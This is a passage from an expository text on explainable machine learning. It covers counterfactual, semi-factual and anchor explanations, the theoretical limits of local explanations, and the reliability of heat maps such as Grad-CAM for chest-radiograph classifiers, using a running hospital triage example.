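An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The calculation used to find one can be identical to the search for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues note that DeepFool, a well-known attack on image models, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the class the model assigns.

The results look different because attacks usually spread tiny, barely visible changes over many pixels, producing images that fall slightly outside the range of real ones. The purpose also differs, since researchers mainly use adversarial examples to test how robust a model is. Suppose a model stops flagging a lung scan after invisible changes to thousands of pixels. The altered scan is a valid and very close counterfactual, and only the requirements of sparsity and plausibility exclude it. It correctly shows the developer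 that the model is fragile, but it gives a radiologist no visible difference to examine.

### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual is a changed input for which the model gives the same result. Where a counterfactual search minimises the distance, a semi-factual search maximises it:

- counterfactual: the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) such that b(x′) ≠ b(x)
- semi-factual: the x′ with the largest d(x, x′) such that b(x′) = b(x)

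Here b(x) is the decision, flag or no flag. Taken literally, the second formula could return a patient with nothing in common with ours. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) therefore changes one key feature as far as possible and keeps the others close to their original values. For the triage patient, one semi-factual is "even if she were 66, the model would still flag her". For a 40-year-old with normal oxygen, another is "even if his oxygen were low, the model would not flag him".

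The second one might surprise a doctor, but the patient's age explains it. Aryal and Keane's method adds such reasons. It changes the key feature step by step, tracks each feature's contribution with a version of SHAP, and selects the feature whose contribution rises most as the reason. In their example, a customer who borrowed $20,000 could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score was fair.

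Fifteen people saw 32 loan scenarios and were asked which version was more useful. They chose the one with the added reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for refused ones. This shows only that people like to have a reason, because nobody saw a version with a false reason, which might have been just as popular.

### Anchors

The counterfactual "with normal oxygen, no flag" shows that low oxygen was necessary for this patient's flag, but not that it was sufficient. For sufficiency, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule A that the input satisfies and that meets a precision threshold τ:

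precision(A) = P( b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

The cases z come from a chosen distribution, and the rule's coverage is the probability that a case drawn from it satisfies the rule. Here are the possible rules for the triage flag, in the two populations from the discussion of SHAP.

| Rule | Department: precision | Department: coverage | Chest ward: precision | Chest ward: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
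| Over 65 | 20% | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| Low oxygen | 50% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Over 65 and low oxygen | 100% | 10% | 100% | 18% |

In the emergency department, "low oxygen" leads to a flag only half the time, so the anchor needs both "low oxygen" and "over 65". On the chest ward, nearly everyone has low oxygen, so "over 65" alone would be enough if the precision threshold τ were 0.90. Sarpong and Commey note that anchors rely on a sampling distribution closely related to LIME's, so readers need to know which distribution was used for anchors as well.

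A real model has far too many possible rules to check them all. The software starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition, and estimates the precision of each new rule by running the model on sampled cases that satisfy it. It keeps the most precise candidates, extends them again, and returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold τ. Because precision is estimated, the rule is guaranteed to meet τ only with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, and their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting earlier rules.

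In a test of anchors, 26 students with some training in machine learning had to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor answered 43.1% of the cases and got all of those right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89.2%, with 68.3% of those answers correct, or about 61 right and 28 wrong per 100 cases. In a hospital, the 28 mistakes would probably matter more than the additional correct answers. The advantage of anchors didn't appear on re-arrest data, where both groups were correct about 98% of the time after one explanation.

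Anchors work best where the model behaves simply. In *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), two short rules covered 81% of cases for a 400-tree model of hospital readmission. In *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), a model used health records to predict death, and the anchor for one such prediction had a single condition, with a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22.

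Rules for cases near a decision boundary tend to have many conditions and cover few other cases. The income model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, his sex and a nine-year age range. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was borderline.

### Why this rather than that?

The psychological case for counterfactuals is that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) draw on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that a good answer should be selective, allow follow-up questions, and be contrastive, meaning that it explains why one thing happened rather than another. In their example, someone identifies a creature with six legs and four wings as a bee. With two wings it might be a fly, but to be a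 spider it would need eight legs and no wings. The answer to "Why a bee?" therefore depends on whether the alternative is a fly or a spider, and a single importance score for "wings" can't represent both answers.

The same applies in the emergency department. If the doctor wonders why the model flagged this patient and not the 80-year-old in the next bed, who has normal oxygen, the answer is the patient's low oxygen. If she compares the patient with a 40-year-old who also has low oxygen, the answer is the patient's age.

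This is a good argument about the question people are asking, but it doesn't show that a counterfactual improves their understanding. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw feature scores, ordinary counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values. For the triage patient, a range would be "any saturation of 92% or above" instead of "a saturation of 92%".

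Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The difference for ordinary counterfactuals was not significant (p = 0.079). The researchers' claim that ranges are clearly superior is too strong, because they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. No group became significantly better at predicting the model's output. The group with ranges also chose the model's estimate over their own more often when they had full information about the house. Participants tended to make smaller errors when they followed the model, so the better price estimates may partly reflect greater reliance on it rather than better understanding.

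Counterfactual wording adds little when nobody can change the conditions it mentions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a 17-participant study of smart environments, included a scene in which all the relevant conditions were fixed. In that scene, the counterfactual and causal explanations differed only in phrasing, just as "flagged because she is over 65" differs only in phrasing from "not flagged if she were 65 or under".

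### Competing counterfactuals

One objection to counterfactuals is that several can be true at once and give different impressions of the model. A doctor who reads only that normal oxygen would remove the flag may think the model is just an oxygen alarm. If she reads only that a younger patient wouldn't be flagged, she may suspect that the model flags people for being old. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend giving several different counterfactuals, since a single one might mention only facts that the person can't change.

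This helps, but somebody still has to choose which counterfactuals to show, and an organisation could choose those that make it look best. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on it. Those for the three white students mentioned only exam scores, although the model was the same, so a reader who saw only those could miss the dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

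The objection is weaker when the reader has a specific alternative in mind, because that alternative determines which counterfactual is relevant. A fixed printout can't adapt to the alternative a doctor has in mind, but a display that lets the doctor choose it could.

### Changing the input and changing the patient

The more serious objection for medicine is that changing the model's input does not change the patient. In the invented pneumonia example, a valid, close and sparse counterfactual for a patient without asthma is "if you had asthma, your predicted risk would be 0.05 instead of 0.10". This statement describes the model exactly but would be absurd as medical advice.

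Less obvious cases are more dangerous. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes. In one of their counterfactuals, a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. The calculation holds her glucose, weight and everything else fixed, which no real treatment is likely to do. Even if a treatment lowered her score, it might not lower her actual risk.

They acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what the model "believes", and compare this to trusting someone for being a Capricorn, where the belief depends on the star sign whether or not star signs have anything to do with trustworthiness. They concede that medical professionals choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, which is hard to build. One of the main uses they have in mind is checking the data for errors. Changing only the input works for this, as with the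 slipped oxygen sensor, but choosing a treatment requires evidence about what the treatment does.

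## How much a single-case explanation reveals about a complex model

A reader who has only a black-box model's prediction and an explanation of it has to guess how the model treats other cases. Rudin argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions because an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the user can't see where.

### Why a simpler explanation must differ from the model

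Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version of Rudin's starting point. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the shortest program for a model is a million bits long and an explanation is a thousand bits long. If the explanation gave the model's output for every input, it would be a program for the model, and the shortest program would have at most a thousand bits. The explanation must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

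The proof doesn't show how many inputs are affected, or whether those inputs matter. A large network can also compute a simple function. One with millions of parameters might compute nothing more complicated than the triage formula, and then a one-line explanation could match it exactly. Rudin argues that in that case the hospital should use the formula and discard the network.

More importantly, a local explanation, such as the triage patient's counterfactual, can be exactly true however complex the model is, because it isn't meant to copy the model. Rao also finds that an explanation for one region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there. However, *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that even when a valid simple explanation exists, LIME and KernelSHAP may fail to recover it from the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs.

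### Whether the user can see the errors

Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones, users can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

The last step doesn't follow, because a hospital can measure a model's accuracy on past patients without explaining its predictions. The software can also compare the model's output with the explanation's for the current patient and show any disagreement. However, this comparison wouldn't catch an explanation that matches the model's output for the wrong reason, as in Rudin's example of race and re-arrest. It also covers only one patient, and the doctor may apply what she has learned to the next.

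### What a readable model costs

Rudin's conclusion is easiest to accept if readable models are just as accurate. Her best evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these brought significant improvements. The team's most accurate models used few features.

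Rudin also describes a short rule list that matches COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and she calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error.

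Both examples involve tables of meaningful features. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that companies face a different choice. They say most firms that use explanations lack the expertise to build custom readable models, so these firms must choose between off-the-shelf neural networks, such as pre-trained language models, and basic readable models, such as decision trees, which the researchers consider uncompetitive.

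They add that many supposedly readable networks are only partly readable. For example, some language networks use attention, which combines internal representations of a text in a weighted sum. Anyone can read the weights, but the representations come from a black-box network, which may already have mixed information from several words into each one. A large weight at one word's position therefore doesn't show that this word mattered.

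Rudin grants that readable models take more computation and expertise, but thinks the extra effort is worth it when the stakes are high, because a flawed model would do more harm. She proposes that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to, since it would replace a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement for each task. Madsen and colleagues describe what firms can manage in practice, but that doesn't settle how much accuracy a well-built readable model would lose.

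*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a milder case against post-hoc methods. It accepts that they can succeed in principle, but points out that standard training doesn't guarantee the conditions they need, because it optimises for prediction.

### Measuring what an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues assume that the software computes every explanation without error and ask how much the reader then learns about the model.

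They start with a set F of all the functions the model could be, given what the reader already knows. The prediction rules out every function with a different output for this patient. The explanation then rules out every remaining function for which it would be incorrect. They call the explanation informative only if this leaves a less complex set than the prediction alone did.

Counting functions wouldn't work, because both sets are usually infinite, and an explanation can rule out a few odd functions while leaving a set just as varied as before. Günther and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw n cases at random and flip a coin for each, recording σ = +1 or −1. Find the function in the set whose outputs best match the coins, record how well it matches, and average over many draws:

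Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

With outputs between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match every pattern of coin flips has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because a fixed function is as likely to mismatch a flip as to match it.

In the triage example, let +1 mean a flag and −1 no flag. Suppose the four kinds of patient are equally common and one case is drawn at a time. If the reader doesn't know the result for the kind drawn, some function in the set always matches the coin, which counts as 1. If the reader knows the result, all the remaining functions give that result, and the match with the coin averages 0.

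| What the reader knows | Kinds of patient with a known result | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1.00 |
| The model flags this patient | One of four | 0.75 |
| It would not flag her with normal oxygen | Two of four | 0.50 |

The counterfactual lowers the complexity from 0.75 to 0.50, so it is informative. The anchor "over 65 and low oxygen" leaves the complexity at 0.75 because it covers only patients identical to this one, and the reader already knew their result.

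The definition also excludes some faithful explanations. For example, "The score is 0.80 because the model's output is 0.80" describes the model correctly but rules out nothing beyond what the prediction already ruled out.

### Complex models

Real patients have continuous measurements, so there are infinitely many possible inputs, and a counterfactual gives the model's result for only one more of them. A randomly drawn input has no chance of being that one. If the model could be any continuous function, any differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth, knowing its result for that input does not limit its results for others. Günther and colleagues prove that an ordinary counterfactual is uninformative for all three sets of models.

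The exception is a counterfactual that is provably the closest one to the patient's input. Every input closer than that must get the same result as hers, so the explanation reveals the model's result throughout a whole region. In practice, a counterfactual found by search software isn't guaranteed to be the closest.

Gradients have a similar weakness. Consider two invented models that read only a patient's oxygen saturation s, for values from 85% to 100%:

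- Model A: risk = 0.80 − 0.05(s − 88)
- Model B: risk = 0.80 − 0.05(s − 88) + 0.005(s − 88)²

At 88%, both models give a risk of 0.80 and a slope of −0.05. They differ at every other reading, because the squared term is zero only at 88%.

| Saturation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 94% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 98% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Model A stops flagging the patient at 94%, while model B flags her at every reading. Her prediction and gradient can't distinguish the two.

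The proof for gradients extends this idea to all differentiable functions. It starts with the function that best matches the coins and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of the patient until it has the required slope there. The randomly drawn cases lie outside that neighbourhood, so the match is as good as before and the complexity hasn't fallen. The same holds for functions that stay close to a straight line but have tiny, steep wiggles, so gradients can be uninformative even when a model looks almost linear overall.

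SHAP uses the model's outputs over a whole population, but a patient's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough decision tree can keep those quantities fixed while behaving in any way on other inputs, so SHAP is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth. This is true even when the model adds up a separate deep tree for each feature. SHAP then recovers each tree's contribution exactly, but only at this patient's values.

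Anchors are uninformative for the same trees if their precision is below 100%, because a deep tree can have exceptions anywhere the rule applies. An anchor without exceptions is informative for any model, provided it covers a region where patients actually occur.

Whoever supplies an explanation can also manipulate it, but these results hold even for an honest developer debugging her own model.

### What makes an explanation informative again

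An explanation can become informative if the reader knows that the model is simple in the right way.

| Explanation | Uninformative over | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | The slopes are bounded and can't change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Decision trees of any depth | The trees have a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
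| Counterfactual | Continuous or differentiable functions, and trees of any depth | The score can't change quickly, the trees have a known maximum depth, or no closer counterfactual exists |

For gradients, the reader needs a limit on how fast the slope changes, because a limit on the slope alone would still allow it to change abruptly next to the patient. Suppose the reader knows that the slope of a saturation model changes by at most 0.001 per percentage point. At 96%, eight points from the patient, the risk can then differ from the straight line's 0.40 by at most ½ × 0.001 × 8² = 0.032, so it stays below the threshold of 0.50. Model B's slope changes ten times as fast as this limit allows.

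For counterfactuals, the useful condition is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose a model's score for a patient would be 0.30 at a saturation of 92%, and the score can change by at most 0.20 per percentage point. The score then can't exceed 0.50 anywhere between 91% and 93%. The counterfactual now covers a range of readings, but the reader needs to know the score at 92% as well as the fact that the flag disappears there.

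Alternatively, the explanation itself can cover a neighbourhood around the patient. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative over functions with bounded slopes if the developer certifies how little the gradient varies within a stated distance of the patient. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to counterfactuals and SHAP.

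In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she applies again, but the counterfactual held her age at 32. She would probably also assume that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good, which may not be true of a complex model.

An explanation card lists which of these assumptions hold. The researchers built one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, an applicant should raise his savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount would also work as long as he doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists changes that might alter the decision, such as a new job. A counterfactual with such a region of stability is informative, but the region may be too small to help anyone, so the card also gives its size.

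SHAP requires more care. In a heart-disease model, the SHAP scores for age rose with age among the patients most similar to one individual, which suggested that her predicted risk would be higher if she were older. When the researchers changed only her age, the predicted risk fell. Changing her age could also change the SHAP scores of her other features, which a plot for age alone doesn't show. The card for SHAP therefore adds a band showing how much the prediction changes when age changes for similar patients. If the band is wide, the reader shouldn't draw conclusions from the plot.

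Cards depend on the provider to work out the stable region and report it honestly. Working out the region is fairly easy for a decision tree, but trees are among the models Rudin already recommends as readable. Certifying a useful region for a large neural network would probably be much harder.

### The limits of the theorem

The negative results concern what a reader can infer without knowing more about the model. The set of all differentiable functions includes very irregular ones that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. They also acknowledge that they can't yet say how smooth a model must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. Their definition only classifies explanations as informative or not, so an "informative" explanation might reveal very little.

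Günther and colleagues developed the theory for tabular data. They argue that it also applies to images, which are lists of numbers too, but they didn't study its implications for images. They also assess each explanation separately. They say that a collection of uninformative explanations is still uninformative, but that several informative ones together might establish something that one alone couldn't.

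LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting", but the explanation of a single post couldn't give the researchers a reason to expect the same behaviour in other posts. They had that reason because they also knew how closely the word tracked one class in the training data.

A stronger objection is that a doctor may not want to know about the function. If she suspects a slipped sensor, "with a reading of 92%, no flag" answers a real question about this patient, even if the model behaves erratically elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can judge an explanation method formally by treating each case in isolation, and that the methods themselves probe the model on other inputs. This is a fair defence of their framework as a test of methods, but the doctor's counterfactual is still useful. If the nurse repeats the measurement and gets 95%, though, the doctor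 must either assume that the model behaves sensibly between 92% and 95% or run the model again.

### Guessing the direction of a change

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a narrower question that users often try to answer with attributions, namely whether a small increase in a feature will raise or lower the prediction. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

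Suppose a model uses only a patient's oxygen reading and gives her a risk of 0.80, against an average of 0.28. Completeness fixes the score for oxygen at 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.52, whether a slightly higher reading would raise or lower her risk. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a feature's score can also leave this local behaviour undetermined in models with many features, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. One can choose almost any behaviour near the patient, then adjust the model further away to give the feature any score.

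A user who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing. For the worst model in the class, a test that detects 70% of real effects will also report an effect at least 70% of the time when there is none. Tests could do better on a typical model, but in a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the researchers still found that the score had the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time.

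They also tested trained networks, which partly answers the objection that such theorems apply only to strange functions. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, and explained predictions for 20 test cases from each. They then varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its score predicted which way the output would change, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

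The success of gradients is consistent with Günther and colleagues' work. A gradient describes the model in a small enough neighbourhood, but the reader doesn't know how small it must be. The tabular models may have been smooth enough for the neighbourhood to be fairly large, as Bilodeau and colleagues also suspect.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and run the model many times. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature within a range δ can change the output by at least ε, and knows that the output can't change by more than L per unit. With n runs at random values, the probability of detecting such an effect is at least

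1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect when there is none. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs. The test also requires the user to know L, much as Günther and colleagues require a limit on how fast the model can change. A doctor who only wants to know whether a reading of 95% would remove the flag needs neither L nor an attribution, because one run of the model answers her question.

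## Heat maps and other visual explanations

The triage model uses two named facts about a patient, but a model that classifies chest radiographs uses tens of thousands of pixels. A list of scores for that many inputs would be too long to read, so developers display the scores as a heat map. Heat maps are one of three kinds of picture that researchers call visual explanations, and each kind is used to answer a different question.

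### Three kinds of picture

A heat map shows which parts of one image raised the score for a given diagnosis.

Feature visualization produces a synthetic image that strongly excites one unit of the network, meaning one of its internal calculations. The software starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to find

x* = the image x with the largest h(x) − λR(x)

Here h(x) is the unit's output, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and λ sets its strength. If a unit subtracts the brightness of an image's right half from that of its left half, the result without the penalty is white on the left and black on the right. The dog faces in Lipton's example came from a similar procedure. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that such images describe the model overall and not its prediction for a specific input. A radiologist might learn from one that a unit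 reacts to fine parallel lines, but not whether those lines affected a particular patient's result.

The third kind is a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal representations. Before giving its answer, a network converts each image into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Methods such as t-SNE reduce each list to two coordinates, so each image can be plotted as a dot. Images with similar lists usually appear close together, so the plot suggests which images the network represents similarly. If the dots cluster by hospital rather than by disease, the developers should suspect that the network has learned to recognise hospitals.

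Flattening the lists onto a page distorts some of the distances, though. Four images can all be equally far apart in the network's representation, but nobody can place four dots on a page that way. If the dots form a square, the diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the neighbours, a difference created only by the plotting.

### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM is a heat-map method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last layer of these maps because it combines fairly complex patterns, such as parts of objects, with some information about location. The method has four steps:

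1. Calculate the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results, Σ αₖAᵏ.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid over the original image.

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each, with average gradients of 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2.

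| Part of the image | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper left will be the brightest part of the heat map. The upper right contains evidence against the diagnosis, but it looks as blank as the lower right, which contains no evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the intended object. But a doctor weighing a diagnosis could then miss the evidence against it.

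In some networks, the last step only averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, note that the heat map in such networks is an exact rearrangement of the class score. If our network multiplies the total of map 1 by 0.5 and the total of map 2 by −0.2, its score is 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8, and the weighted sums in the table also add up to 1.8. The heat map is therefore faithful to the network's last step, at least before the negative values disappear, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

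The earlier layers are still a black box. Each cell of a late feature map usually depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it colours, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the evidence lies directly under it.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

Integrated gradients can score every pixel separately. For an image x and a baseline image x̄, the score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

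where S is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. The baseline is meant to represent the absence of any features, and developers typically use a black image. This is an awkward choice for radiographs, because air looks dark on them and can itself be the finding, as when it surrounds a collapsed lung.

A hypothetical model checks one region for such air and scores it 1 − x, where x is the region's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The patient's region is completely black, so the score is 1.

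| Baseline | Model's score for the baseline | Integrated gradients score for the region |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1.0 |

With a black baseline, the heat map leaves out the only region that the model uses. The calculation is correct, because that region of the patient's image doesn't differ from the baseline, but a radiologist would read the blank area as irrelevant.

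DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, average over many real baselines rather than rely on one arbitrary baseline, a method called expected gradients. Their baselines were radiographs of patients without COVID-19, so their maps show how an image differs from those radiographs. When they took the baselines from another data set, the maps for several radiographs were similar. They also argue that methods of this kind are guaranteed to give importance to the pixels that matter and none to the others. The black-baseline example shows that any such guarantee depends on the baseline.

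### Maps from randomized networks

A heat map can look sensible even if it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by erasing what networks had learned and checking whether their heat maps changed.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output layer down, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 stages. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels of small image data sets and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks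 trained on the correct labels.

| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | – | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the last feature maps | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network | Barely changed with random weights, and still looked plausible with shuffled labels |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Barely changed with random weights |
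| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | Multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the baseline | Looked similar, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down |

The last row shows that visual inspection can mislead. In an image of a white digit on a black background, multiplying by brightness gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's outline remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps before and after randomization were still similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

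They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. Because an object's edges are often where a person would expect the important features to be, a viewer could easily mistake highlighted edges for the network's reasons.

Later researchers used the tests to improve methods and refined the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the network has learned random labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that both locate and name objects. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the methods that leave the gradient calculation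 unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but the results depended on how the researchers randomized the weights. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues had found identical results with two distributions of random weights.

Part of the difficulty is deciding when two maps count as similar. Integrated gradients does badly when the maps are compared by eye but well when they are compared by signed ranks. Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that even a random network's architecture makes it process images in a certain way. A map that stays similar after randomization may therefore reflect the architecture, which is rarely what a doctor wants to know about.

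Failing the tests is strong evidence against using a method to find out what a network has learned, but passing them is only weak evidence in its favour. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass both tests because its picture would change completely after each randomization, yet the picture would explain nothing about the network.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

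Another common test is whether a map highlights the place a radiologist would point to. Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark for this, CheXlocalize, in 2022. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which uses it to test language models that can process images, describes how it works. Two board-certified radiologists outlined the findings on chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital, and three others marked the same images to provide a human comparison. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the reference outline. In the original tests, all seven heat-map methods did worse overall than the radiologists, and the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

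Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks trained on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 38.1% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%. Grad-CAM's hit rate varied greatly between findings. For DenseNet-121, it was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in the NIH images but 5.3% for pleural thickening, a thickened lining of the lung, in images from Hanoi.

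The result for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is large and always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested how much of a map's success comes from such regularities. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted region of each map, then moved it to a nearby position, a random position or the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met a loose standard of overlap every time. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes for only two of eight findings, while the three radiologists beat them for four to seven. The radiologists' results show that the task was possible, but the maps often added little to a good guess about where a disease usually appears.

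Coarse grids make precise localization harder. In Qiu's study, DenseNet-121's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the radiograph, while a radiologist's box covers 8.2% on average. Grad-CAM's boxes were typically 2.8 times as large as the radiologists'. Intersection over union, a common measure of overlap, divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. A box 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's can therefore score at most 1/2.8, or 0.36, even if it contains the whole finding.

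A low overlap score could result from a problem with the network or with the heat-map method. If the network diagnoses a collapsed lung from a side marker, a faithful map should highlight the marker instead of the lung. Overlap therefore measures plausibility, and improving it can make a map less faithful. Qiu built PACE, which multiplies the classifier's map by a second map from a separate network that marks anything unusual compared with a reference population. In an exploratory analysis, PACE matched the radiologists' boxes better than the standard methods did. Qiu also covered patches of each image, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared these changes with the maps. By this measure, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods tested. This is unsurprising because one of its two maps comes from a network that plays no part in the diagnosis.

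### Where, but not what or why

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not what the network detected there. Suppose a network gives a patient a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, and the heat map is bright over the right lung. The network may have responded to a cloudy area, which radiologists call an opacity, to a tube lying across the lung, or to a faint mark left by the scanner. In the Grad-CAM example, the upper left scored 2.0 because map 1 had a value of 4 there. If map 1 detects opacities in one network and tubes in another, both networks can produce the same numbers and the same heat map. Someone would have to find out separately what the filter that produces map 1 detects.

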